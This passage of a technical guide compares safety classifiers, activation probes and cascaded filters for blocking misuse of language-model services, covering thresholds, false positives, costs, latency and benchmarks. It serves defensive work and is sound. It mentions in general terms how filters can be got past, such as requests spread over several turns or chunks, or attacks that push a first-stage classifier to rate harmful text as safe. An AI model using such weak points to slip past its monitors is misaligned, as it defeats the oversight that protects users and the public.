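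This solved only part of the problem. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware reports these false positive rates from its internal test:

| Languages | 0.8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| 19 mostly European languages | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Six Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Eight languages of India and Nepal | 68.5% | 60.7% |

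At these settings, HaloGuard would be nearly unusable for a service with many users who write in Hindi or Thai. HaloGuard's English rates are also several times higher than its rates on public benchmarks, perhaps because the internal test contains more harmless prompts on dangerous subjects.

### Fine-tuning and setting the threshold

Anthropic makes its request classifier by fine-tuning a language model to output the verdict as its next token. The first system also has a separate answer classifier, which predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Anthropic has published the training formulas, but it starts from Claude models, which outsiders can't download.

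Astroware fine-tuned two open Qwen3.5 models on two H100 GPUs, which took 8 hours for the smaller model and 31 for the larger. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the two runs cost about $48 and $186. These figures exclude failed runs, staff and the generation of more than a million prompts, for which Astroware gives no cost. The smaller classifier runs on one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory and has an Apache 2.0 licence.

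Anthropic set the thresholds of its first practical system by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. These limits included a 5% false positive rate on single questions from WildChat and an increase of 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Any developer can repeat this with the same public data, but Anthropic could then check the result on real Claude conversations that it keeps private.

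HaloGuard's documentation is inconsistent about classification thresholds. According to the technical report, each category has its own threshold, so a developer could treat biological weapons more strictly than defamation. But the model cards list one threshold for all categories, 0.65 for the smaller version and 0.50 for the larger. The software returns the underlying probability, so developers can set their own threshold.

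### HaloGuard's benchmark scores

Astroware compared HaloGuard with eight other open classifiers on seven public sets of prompts. The table shows F1 scores. The "best other" column gives the highest score among the eight on each set, and its last row gives the highest average of any single classifier among them.

| Test set | Llama Guard 4 | Best other | HaloGuard, 0.8 billion | HaloGuard, 4 billion |
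|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set | 73.5 | 81.0 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| Aegis | 67.8 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 70.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| ToxicChat | 51.3 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 97.2 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 73.0 | 88.9 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Average | 75.9 | 87.0 | 90.9 | 92.1 |

The smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. For the larger version, the abstract gives an average F1 of 92.0 and a false positive rate of 3.5%, but a detailed table gives 92.1 and 4.7%. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B* model card mentions the conflict but doesn't resolve it, so it is unclear whether the larger version wrongly flags fewer harmless prompts than the smaller one or slightly more.

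HaloGuard may have had an advantage on four of the sets, because Astroware used training prompts, though not test prompts, from ToxicChat, WildGuard and both versions of Aegis as examples of style. Two of HaloGuard's largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. But it also leads clearly on the OpenAI set, which isn't among the listed sources, and trails on the original Aegis even though Astroware drew on it. Familiar style is therefore probably only part of the reason for HaloGuard's leads.

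Astroware also reviewed 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard disagreed with a benchmark's label. It judged the label wrong in 51.5% of them, HaloGuard wrong in 45.6%, and the rest too ambiguous to decide. Most of the labels it judged wrong were on prompts marked harmful that HaloGuard had let through, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" or for a plan for world domination. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller version's share of missed harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1%.

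Some of these labels do look wrong, but the corrected score is too favourable. Astroware judged the cases by its own constitution, the same rules it had used to generate the training data. It also reviewed only the cases where HaloGuard disagreed with a benchmark, so if both had wrongly called a harmless joke harmful, the case would still count as a success. The other classifiers got no such review, which would presumably have raised their scores too. The uncorrected scores are therefore the fairer basis for comparison.

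No one seems to have published an independent test of HaloGuard, and few people may have tried it, since the page for the smaller version showed 15 downloads in a month. Astroware claims it is the first deployable open classifier of this kind. Whether that is true depends on what counts as deployable, because an individual developer had already put a *Constitutional Safety Classifier* online, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

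### Why these scores don't show robustness

Each benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, and HaloGuard judges each prompt once, but Anthropic's paid testers could keep changing their approach for tens of hours. A classifier that catches every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests might still fail within an hour against someone with a new cipher, and one that lets through many crude jokes may be very hard to get past with questions about nerve agents. Astroware doesn't report HaloGuard's recall on weapons or cyberattacks separately, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it would resist a persistent attacker on those topics.

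The false positive rates aren't comparable either. HaloGuard's 4.3% comes from benchmarks that include many harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, while Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of all traffic. A developer could run HaloGuard on WildChat to get a figure more comparable to Anthropic's.

Checking only requests is a more basic weakness. Anthropic tested its first classifiers on a sample of prompts from its bounty programme. About 14% of the attacks succeeded when the model's own refusals were the only defence, 2% when Anthropic added a request classifier, and 0.5% when it also added an answer classifier. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the request classifier missed.

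HaloGuard's standard setup also classifies only the user's last message, so it could miss a harmful request built up over several turns. It splits any message longer than 1,200 tokens into overlapping pieces and flags the whole message if any piece looks harmful. This catches a dangerous question buried in a long document, but not one spread so widely that every piece looks harmless.

Astroware runs a weekly contest in which people have four days to submit attacks on an AI agent that HaloGuard protects. Astroware then spends three days retraining the classifier on the successful attacks. This could become a good substitute for an expensive bounty programme, but Astroware has not yet published success rates from the contest, so outsiders can't tell how much HaloGuard has improved.

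### How a linear probe scores an answer

The same labelled examples can train a linear probe. While the protected model writes, each token produces a long list of numbers in each of the model's layers. These are the activations. The probe joins the lists for token *t* into one list, *a*(*t*), and computes a score:

*z*(*t*) = *W* · *a*(*t*) + *b*

*W* holds one learned weight for each activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the results and *b* to get a score. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the score into an estimated probability of harm, so a score of zero means 50%.

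A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

*m*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − 15)] / 16

If one token scores 12 and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is −18 / 16, or about −1.1. The estimated probability of harm is then about 25%, although the token scoring 12 would have put it above 99.9% on its own. In use, the software replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that it has to store only one number.

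The second difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an answer that is still incomplete. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared paragraph, because it appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight:

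*w*(*t*) = e^(*m*(*t*)/τ) / Σ e^(*m*(*s*)/τ)

loss = Σ *w*(*t*) × *L*(*t*)

The sum in the first formula runs over all scored positions *s* in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. *L*(*t*) is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, equal to −ln σ(*m*(*t*)) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − σ(*m*(*t*))) if it is harmless. The setting τ determines how strongly the weights favor the highest scores, and the researchers used τ = 1. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss.

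Suppose an exchange has only three scored positions, with averages of −4, −2 and 3. Their weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992, so the loss depends almost entirely on the last position. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.07, because the low scores at the beginning add almost nothing. With equal weights, the loss would be about 2.06. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 3.03. This heavy penalty makes sense because one false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

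On a fixed set of attacks, the probe did best with both the averaging and the weighting, and worst with neither. It also did better the more layers it used. It needed only about a quarter of the examples that Anthropic had collected for its classifiers, and adding more didn't help. Anthropic trained the probe on the outputs of a larger classifier, but labels taken directly from the generated data worked about equally well. This helps smaller developers, who may not have a larger classifier.

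### What a probe costs to run

Each weight in a probe takes one multiplication and one addition per token. The figure of about 377,000 operations that Cunningham and colleagues give for Gemma 3 27B assumes 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters similarly needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token. For an answer of 500 tokens, the probe needs about 188 million operations and the classifier about 4 trillion. Gemma's exact dimensions hardly matter to this comparison, because with twice as many layers and twice as many activations in each, the probe would still need only about 1.5 million operations per token.

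The protected model needs about 54 billion operations per token. The separate classifier would add about 15% to that, and the probe less than 0.001%, so in a cascade that starts with a probe, nearly all the added computation comes from the second stage. The developer still has to adapt the software that runs the model to pass the activations to the probe, which may take more effort than training the probe.

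A probe needs the model's activations, which are available only to whoever runs the model. Customers of a leading developer's API could run a small open model on the text they receive and attach a probe to that, but they would be paying for a separate classifier. A company that rents an open-weight model from a hosting service is in the same position unless the host runs the probe.

### Reusing more of the protected model

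A developer can also build a classifier that reuses the protected model's layers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of doing this. They trained each classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons, and compared it with separate classifiers of different sizes.

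| Method | Added computation, as a share of the model's own | Performed about as well as |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier that adds 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | A classifier that adds between 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about biological harm | 3% | A classifier that adds between 2% and 9% |
| Retrained copy of the last layer | 4.25% | A classifier that adds 25% |

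Most of the figures for added computation are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the dimensions of its models secret, so the ranking of the probes is more useful. A probe that averages over the whole prompt does badly because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average of a long text. A running average avoids this with almost no extra computation.

The retrained layer is the most interesting option for a company that hosts its own model. The company copies the last layer and trains only the copy to recognise harmful prompts, so the original model's answers don't change. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. A cascade with either the retrained layer or the running-average probe as its first stage used less than a tenth of the computation needed to run a full-size classifier on everything, with little loss in performance.

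These monitors checked only prompts, and nobody had tried to defeat them directly. The human attacks in the test were aimed at a different system. Anthropic's newest filter later held up well against paid testers, but it combines a probe with a separate classifier, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would do alone.

### Probes on open models in 2026

Researchers outside the leading companies have studied probes on open-weight models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples were enough to train a probe on each of 12 models. Checking a prompt took about 4 milliseconds. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes larger probes, with 12.6 million parameters, that read only the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They reached an F1 of 99% on one public benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others.

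A developer could train such a probe in an afternoon, but neither study tested it against people trying to evade it. According to the study of 12 models, scores averaged over all thresholds can also be misleading. One classifier with 9 billion parameters scored 0.94 on such a measure but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

A developer who moves to a new version of the same model may be able to keep using the old probe, at least until a new one is ready. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), researchers trained probes on base models from four families, then applied them to two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as they had on the base models.

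A threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer would have to reset the threshold and measure false positives on the service's own traffic before letting such a probe block anything.

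## Setting thresholds and estimating the running cost

The right threshold and the running cost depend on a service's traffic. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, ten of them seriously harmful, and each request and answer together total 2,000 tokens. The prices below are actual prices from May to November 2026.

### How many exchanges the filter flags

The service would wrongly flag about 110,000 of its million daily exchanges at the 11% false positive rate that Meta measured for Llama Guard 4 in English. It would flag 500 in total, including correct flags, at the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's newest filter. If Llama Guard 4 caught seven of the day's ten harmful exchanges, only about one in 16,000 of its flags would be correct. Up to one in 50 of the Anthropic filter's flags could be correct. Reviewers who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 3,700 hours a day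 to read 110,000 flags and 17 hours to read 500.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two filters. Meta's figure comes from its own test set and averages over 13 harm categories. Such test sets usually have many more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, though Meta doesn't describe what is in this one. Anthropic's figure is a share of real traffic and covers only CBRN weapons. A developer who ran Llama Guard 4 on ordinary traffic with only the weapons category would probably get far fewer than 110,000 flags, but would have to try it to know the number.

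With invented error rates, the effect of different thresholds might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught, of 10 | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 20,000 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 5,000 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 catches one more harmful exchange a day and flags 500 more harmless ones. The next step down also catches one more but flags another 4,000 harmless ones, and the last step flags another 15,000. Whether a step is worthwhile depends on how much harm one exchange could do and on what happens after a flag. Sending 15,000 exchanges a day to a second classifier might be worthwhile to stop one person building a weapon, but blocking 15,000 people a day to stop one fraudster clearly would not be.

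Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* advises developers of high-stakes products to accept more false positives for higher recall, and to measure recall on the harms that matter in their field. With one million harmless inputs a day, even a 1% false positive rate would mean 10,000 wrong flags daily. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports that Roblox's newest voice classifier has 61% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

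### Calibrating on public conversations

A developer can set a first threshold on public conversations that are mostly harmless, such as WildChat. To flag 0.1% of 100,000 conversations, the developer sorts them by score and puts the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. It's worth reading the hundred flagged conversations, because some may be harmful and shouldn't count as false positives. A sample of 10,000 would be too small, because a classifier with a true flag rate of 0.1% would flag about 10 conversations on average but could easily flag as few as 4 or as many as 17 by chance.

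The flag rate on a service's own traffic may be quite different from the rate on the dataset used to set the threshold. Anthropic set thresholds for three versions of its filter using a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, and Cunningham and colleagues found that these versions then refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. A developer who expected 1,000 flags a day from the WildChat setting might therefore get between 360 and 730. Zentropi, the company behind the CoPE classifiers, similarly says in *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) that no calibration suits every platform because each has a different mix of content.

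The next step is to run the classifier on the service's own traffic without acting on its flags, as Anthropic did for a month. The delivery company DoorDash started before it had chosen its models. According to InfoQ, it ran a free moderation tool in the background of its chat service for a couple of months to learn how many messages were unsafe. It found that a small single-digit percentage were, so even a modest sample contained plenty of unsafe messages to study.

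Measuring recall is harder for a developer worried about weapons. If ten exchanges in a million are harmful, staff could read thousands at random without finding one, so the developer has to measure recall on attacks written to test the classifier.

### What it costs to check everything

DeepInfra, a hosting company, charged $0.18 per million tokens for Meta's Llama Guard 4 in May 2026. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists the same price in November. The example service produces two billion tokens a day. At that price, checking all of them once would cost $360 a day, or about $131,000 a year.

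gpt-oss-safeguard also has to read a policy and write out its reasoning. The length of the reasoning varies a lot: ROOST mentions hundreds of tokens per decision for models of this kind, and Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* page says they may produce thousands. The table assumes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for gpt-oss-safeguard and a 500-token policy for every classifier that reads one.

| Classifier and host | Price per million tokens | Cost per day |
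|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, DeepInfra | $0.18 | $360 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenRouter | $0.075 input, $0.30 output | $488 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, AWS Bedrock | $0.07 input, $0.20 output | $375 |
| CoPE-B-S1, Zentropi and Parasail | $0.01 | $25 |

The OpenRouter price for OpenAI's model dates from June. The AWS price comes from *Openai.Gpt Oss Safeguard 20b*, a page on the price-comparison site TokenCalc, so a developer should check it with Amazon.

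CoPE-B-S1 is an open-weight classifier that Zentropi released in October 2026. It reads a policy and scores several categories at once without generating text. Zentropi and its hosting partner are giving away two trillion tokens, after which the price in the table applies. In Zentropi's test of how well models follow a supplied policy, CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045. Llama Guard 4 was bound to do badly because Meta trained it on fixed categories. Zentropi designed both the test and the small model that scored best on it, and a high score doesn't show that CoPE-B-S1 can recognise a dangerous question about nerve agents.

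Reasoning accounts for more than half of the OpenRouter bill for gpt-oss-safeguard. With 300 tokens of reasoning per exchange, the total would fall to $278 a day, less than for Llama Guard 4. With 3,000 tokens, it would rise to almost $1,090. So a developer should try the low reasoning setting first and measure how much it reduces accuracy.

A long policy also adds to the cost, because the model processes it again for every exchange. At OpenRouter's price, a 500-token policy costs $37.50 a day and a 10,000-token policy costs $750. OpenRouter charges half as much for cached input, where the host has stored its earlier processing of the same text. Putting the policy before the text to be classified, as gpt-oss-safeguard's format already does, lets the host reuse this work.

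These estimates assume one check per exchange, after the answer is complete. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are in the request. If the service checks the request first and then the whole exchange, Llama Guard 4 processes 3,500 tokens and the daily cost rises to $630. If the service also checks the exchange after every 100 tokens of the answer, the total rises to 10,500 tokens per exchange and $1,890 per day. Caching would remove most of the increase, but DeepInfra's page lists no lower price for cached input.

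### Running the classifier on rented hardware

A developer can also rent GPUs and run Llama Guard 4 itself. The model has 12 billion parameters, so it needs about 24 billion operations per token. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, one GPU can check about 1.4 billion tokens a day, and the example service needs 1.4 GPUs on average. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, the service needs three GPUs. At the $3 an hour per GPU assumed earlier, these would cost $216 a day.

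This saves $144 a day compared with the hosted price, but the saving would quickly disappear if an engineer had to spend much time keeping the system running. One GPU costs $72 a day even when idle, and DeepInfra would check 200,000 exchanges for the same money, so a service that handles fewer than that each day would save nothing.

Self-hosting also keeps users' conversations on machines the developer controls, and it lets the developer read the classifier's probability for each verdict and set a threshold on it. The developer can also cache the conversation so far, which makes it affordable to check a response while it is being written.

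A company that hosts its own model may find extra computation a more useful measure than dollars. Llama Guard 4 has 44% as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, so checking every token once adds roughly 44% to the operations Gemma needs. That is more than even OpenAI reports for its safety reasoning, which used up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches, or about 19% on top of everything else.

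### When a cascade saves money

The average cost per exchange of a two-stage cascade is:

cost = *c*1 + *e* × *c*2

Here *c*1 and *c*2 are the costs of running each stage on one exchange, and *e* is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything if *e* is below 1 − *c*1/*c*2.

Anthropic's figures fit this formula fairly well. In its first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With *c*2 set to 1, the cost is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77% of the total, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report. By the formula, the large classifier alone should cost 2.3 times as much as the cascade, but their other figures give 1.8 times. They rounded several of the inputs, which probably explains part of the gap.

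Replacing the small classifier with a linear probe makes *c*1 almost zero. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the cost fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.433. In an earlier experiment on a fixed set of exchanges, a cascade with a probe caught more attacks than the large classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation, which by the formula means it escalated only about 1% of exchanges. The saving in production was closer to a factor of 18, so a developer who budgets from a benchmark could underestimate the running cost.

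Once the first stage accounts for most of the running cost, improving the second saves little. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found something similar for cascades of general language models. Adding intermediate stages brought almost no benefit, and on four of five datasets a small router that chose a model in advance beat the best cascade, apparently because a cascade always adds the cost of running the cheap model first. A probe avoids most of that first-stage cost.

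Researchers have also looked for better ways to decide which inputs to escalate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, train a router to pick out inputs that a large guard model gets right and a small one gets wrong. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, object to the common practice of escalating whatever the first stage is unsure about, because the second stage may be no better on those inputs. Their method estimates how much the second stage would help and, with high probability, keeps computation within a budget. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) extends the idea to several guard models of increasing cost.

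A rule that escalates only uncertain cases would also let through a harmful exchange if an attacker got the first stage to rate it safe with high confidence. It is safer to escalate every exchange with a harm score above a low threshold, including those the first stage rates as probably harmless.

### Building one from open tools

The obvious open cascade, with Llama Guard 4 in front of gpt-oss-safeguard, is a poor investment. The table uses the OpenRouter price for the second stage and the escalation rate from Meta's test for Llama Guard 4. We assume that the other two first stages escalate at the same rate as Anthropic's first stage did.

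| First stage, before gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Share escalated | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | All traffic | $488 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11% | $414 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 10% | $74 |
| Linear probe | 5.5% | $27 |

Llama Guard 4 saves only 15% because it costs nearly three-quarters as much as the classifier behind it. If the reasoning averaged 300 tokens, adding Llama Guard 4 would raise the bill from $278 to $391. CoPE-B-S1 would cut costs much more, and a developer could give it a short policy that covers only whether an exchange might concern weapons. The probe costs the least but works only for a company that runs the protected model.

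Adding a cheap second stage also changes the best threshold for the first. In the invented example above, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 flagged 15,000 more harmless exchanges. Sending these to gpt-oss-safeguard instead of blocking them adds about $7 a day, and the service catches one more harmful exchange if the second stage also flags it.

If the first stage passes on 100,000 exchanges a day and the service wants no more than 500 flags a day, the second stage can wrongly flag only about 0.5% of those exchanges. The harmless exchanges that reach it are the ones that look most like harmful ones, so a classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary conversations could do far worse here. OpenAI's published tests of gpt-oss-safeguard don't measure its performance on such exchanges, so the developer has to test the second stage on exchanges that its own first stage has escalated.

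ROOST and Musubi published a guide to such choices, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, in October 2026. As Ponak and colleagues describe it, the first part compares models by their accuracy on the developer's own policy, their cost at the developer's scale, their speed and how easily they adapt to policy changes. The second part covers when to use a cascade, how to set thresholds and escalation paths, and when a single model is better. One example is a filter for live chat that combines PolicyLM with Roblox's open models, including a classifier for personal information. A developer concerned with weapons can use the same four criteria but still needs its own policy and test cases.

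### How long users wait

A filter that is cheap enough may still be too slow. On OpenRouter, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took about 0.21 seconds to start responding and generated 460 tokens a second, so a decision with 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 2.4 seconds. In a cascade that escalates 5.5% of traffic, the delay averages 0.13 seconds across all traffic, but the 55,000 people affected each day wait the full 2.4 seconds. Many of them are probably asking legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

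Classifiers that don't generate text are much faster. Cadena 3's *Musubi lanza un modelo de decisión AI para moderación de contenido* reports Musubi's claim that PolicyLM-1.7B applies a policy in under 50 milliseconds. DoorDash first planned to have a large language model check each message before delivery, but ZenML reports that calls took 2 to 10 seconds on average and that four million a day would have been too expensive. DoorDash trained its own small model instead and, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Content Moderation at Scale*, now sends only 0.2% of content to costly models and handles most messages in under 300 milliseconds. A misuse filter probably needs to escalate more than 0.2%, because DoorDash mostly deals with abuse between people, who rarely spend days disguising a message.

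The developer can hide some of the delay by checking the request while the main model starts work, as Artificial Analysis points out, but checking the answer may require holding back text until the classifier has read it. Releasing the text in small batches shortens the wait but requires more checks. Developers should also measure delays at realistic traffic levels. Artificial Analysis timed the guard models it tested on fast B200-class GPUs with one request at a time, so its results don't include time spent queuing behind other users.

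### Reviewers and appeals

Open classifiers can cut the computing bill from hundreds of dollars a day to tens, but people still have to review flags and handle appeals. At two minutes each, 500 flags take about 17 hours a day, which comes to about $670 if reviewers cost $40 an hour. If one in ten wrongly flagged users appeals and each appeal takes ten minutes, that adds eight hours and $330, for a total of about $1,000 a day. The wage and times are assumptions, but even at half these costs, people would cost far more than the $27 or $74 for the classifiers.

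Free software helps organise this work. ROOST offers Coop, a console in which staff review flagged content, and Osprey, a rules engine that Bluesky and Discord use to detect abuse. Neither supplies the reviewers, and a flag about biology may need a reviewer with scientific training, who will cost more than $40 an hour. Willner (2026) argues in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that review and appeals are expensive largely because older classifiers apply policies imprecisely. He co-founded Zentropi, so he has an interest in the argument, but a more accurate classifier would plausibly reduce both costs. It would help less with rare weapons misuse, where nearly all flags are false even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

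The developer can save more by blocking automatically and reviewing only accounts with repeated flags. Suppose the million exchanges come from 50,000 users who each have 20 a day. If the filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random, only two or three users a day would get two or more flags, and one reviewer could check them all in a morning. In practice, flags cluster on people who study or work with dangerous subjects. A toxicology student revising for an exam could easily get five in an evening, so someone would still have to read the conversations before closing an account.

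## Testing the filter against the target

After choosing classifiers and setting their thresholds, a developer still has to test whether the filter meets the target. Published comparisons can narrow the choice of classifier, but they contain little about weapons or advanced cyberattacks, so the developer has to run most of the tests for those risks itself.

### Comparisons by outsiders and rivals

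The most independent comparison is from August 2026. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models, none of which they had developed. Their 1,993 requests combined unsafe ones in English and Chinese from S-Eval, a public test set, with harmless ones from WildChat. Four small open models, two of them altered so that they seldom refuse, responded to the requests. After removing incomplete responses, the researchers had 5,000 examples, each with a request, the model's written reasoning and its answer. Three large language models labelled each part as safe or unsafe, and the researchers used the majority label.

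The guard models did best on requests, with an average F1 of 75.8%, and worst on reasoning, with 66.3%. A model's reasoning sometimes contains harmful details even when its answer is a refusal, so a service that shows users the reasoning has to filter it too.

Three other comparisons come from researchers testing their own classifiers. In *AprielGuard* (2025), the software company ServiceNow compared its guard model of that name with others on 11 public test sets. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law to test a classifier they had trained for those fields. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that handles text, images, video and audio. The table shows F1 scores on text, in per cent. A dash means the researchers didn't test that classifier.

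| Test | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma, 9 billion | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Best in the test | Own product tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, requests | 66.5 | 60.5 | 87.0 | PolyGuard, 91.2 | No |
| Wu and colleagues, reasoning | 50.7 | 59.0 | 79.6 | YuFeng-XGuard, 84.3 | No |
| Wu and colleagues, answers | 62.9 | 57.9 | 81.4 | YuFeng-XGuard, 86.1 | No |
| *AprielGuard*, 11 public sets | 77 | 65 | 85 | Qwen3Guard, 89 | Yes, scored 88 |
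| Choi and colleagues, requests | – | 17.3 | – | ExpGuard, 93.3 | Yes, the winner |
| Choi and colleagues, answers | – | 9.3 | – | ExpGuard, 92.7 | Yes, the winner |
| Zhu and colleagues, requests | 62.8 | 70.6 | – | Qwen3Guard, 84.3 | Yes, scored 83.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, answers | 60.0 | 56.0 | – | Qwen3Guard, 78.8 | Yes, scored 75.3 |

Of the three classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard scored highest in both comparisons that included it. In ServiceNow's comparison, it caught 86% of harmful items, while Llama Guard 4 caught 67% and ShieldGemma caught 52%. It also wrongly flagged 14% of harmless items, at least twice the rate of either other classifier.

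Llama Guard 4's recall of 67% is close to the 69% that Meta measured in English. It caught only 44% of a set of harmful requests in eight languages, which also fits Meta's low figure for languages other than English. For Prompt Guard 2, ServiceNow's results were worse than Meta's. Across ten public collections of jailbreaks and similar attacks, the larger version caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 17% of other texts, while Meta had reported 97.5% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Different definitions of an attack may explain part of the gap, because Meta narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques and some of these collections are broader.

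The classifiers did much worse on simulated tasks carried out by AI agents. In an internal ServiceNow test of 4,326 such tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 46% of the harmful cases, Llama Guard 4 caught 21% and ShieldGemma caught 3%. Llama Guard 4 flagged 32% of the safe cases, a larger share than it flagged of the harmful ones. ServiceNow had trained AprielGuard on agent data, so the test favours its own product. Still, results from chat may not apply to services that run agents.

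### General models compared with specialised guards

In October 2026, two general models beat every specialised guard in a comparison by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*. The researchers collected about 184,000 items from 37 sources and tested seven general models and eight guards, most of which accept text, images, audio and video. They didn't include Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma or gpt-oss-safeguard. Each model received three scores out of 100, which the researchers combined like this:

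balanced score = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3)

The safety score measures how well the model catches harmful items, and the utility score measures how well it lets ordinary harmless items through. The reliability score measures how rarely it flags harmless items that resemble an attack, or items whose content the researchers had blanked out. Because the formula multiplies the three scores, high scores in two areas can't make up for a very low score in the third.

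The general models MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.9 and 87.6, while the best guard, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. These results suggest that a developer could try a capable general model as the second stage of a cascade, where it would check only a small share of traffic. They don't show that specialised training is useless, because MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as OmniGuard-7B.

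Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned three general models as guards, using items they had kept out of the test. One, Qwen3-Omni-30B, improved by 6.1 points on ordinary harmful items and 21.2 points on jailbreaks, but its reliability fell by 12.4 points. A developer who fine-tunes a classifier should therefore retest it on harmless material.

### Why the scores disagree

Llama Guard 4 beats ShieldGemma by 12 points in ServiceNow's comparison, but trails it by 8 points on requests in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. Different ways of averaging results can produce a difference like this. ServiceNow's overall scores apparently pool all 44,699 items, 16,266 of which come from one test set, SafeRLHF. Llama Guard 4 scores 88% on that set and ShieldGemma scores 56%. If the eight sets that contain both harmful and harmless items count equally, both classifiers average 73%.

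Results also depend on how the researchers run a classifier. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma flagged far too much harmless material, while in ServiceNow's test it flagged only 7% of harmless items and missed almost half the harmful ones. Users must give ShieldGemma a guideline and a threshold, and the two teams probably chose different ones. Similarly, gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in policy, so its results depend on the one it is given. OpenAI measured an F1 of 79.9% for the smaller version on ToxicChat with a prompt written for that dataset. ServiceNow measured 70% with a policy based on its own taxonomy.

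A classifier can also score badly because its taxonomy differs from the test's. OpenAI's moderation service scored an F1 of 0.5% on the requests in Choi and colleagues' test, presumably because OpenAI built it to find content such as hate and violence, not harmful financial or legal requests. ServiceNow avoided some of these mismatches by comparing only whether each classifier called content safe or unsafe, but its results don't show how well each one recognises content about weapons.

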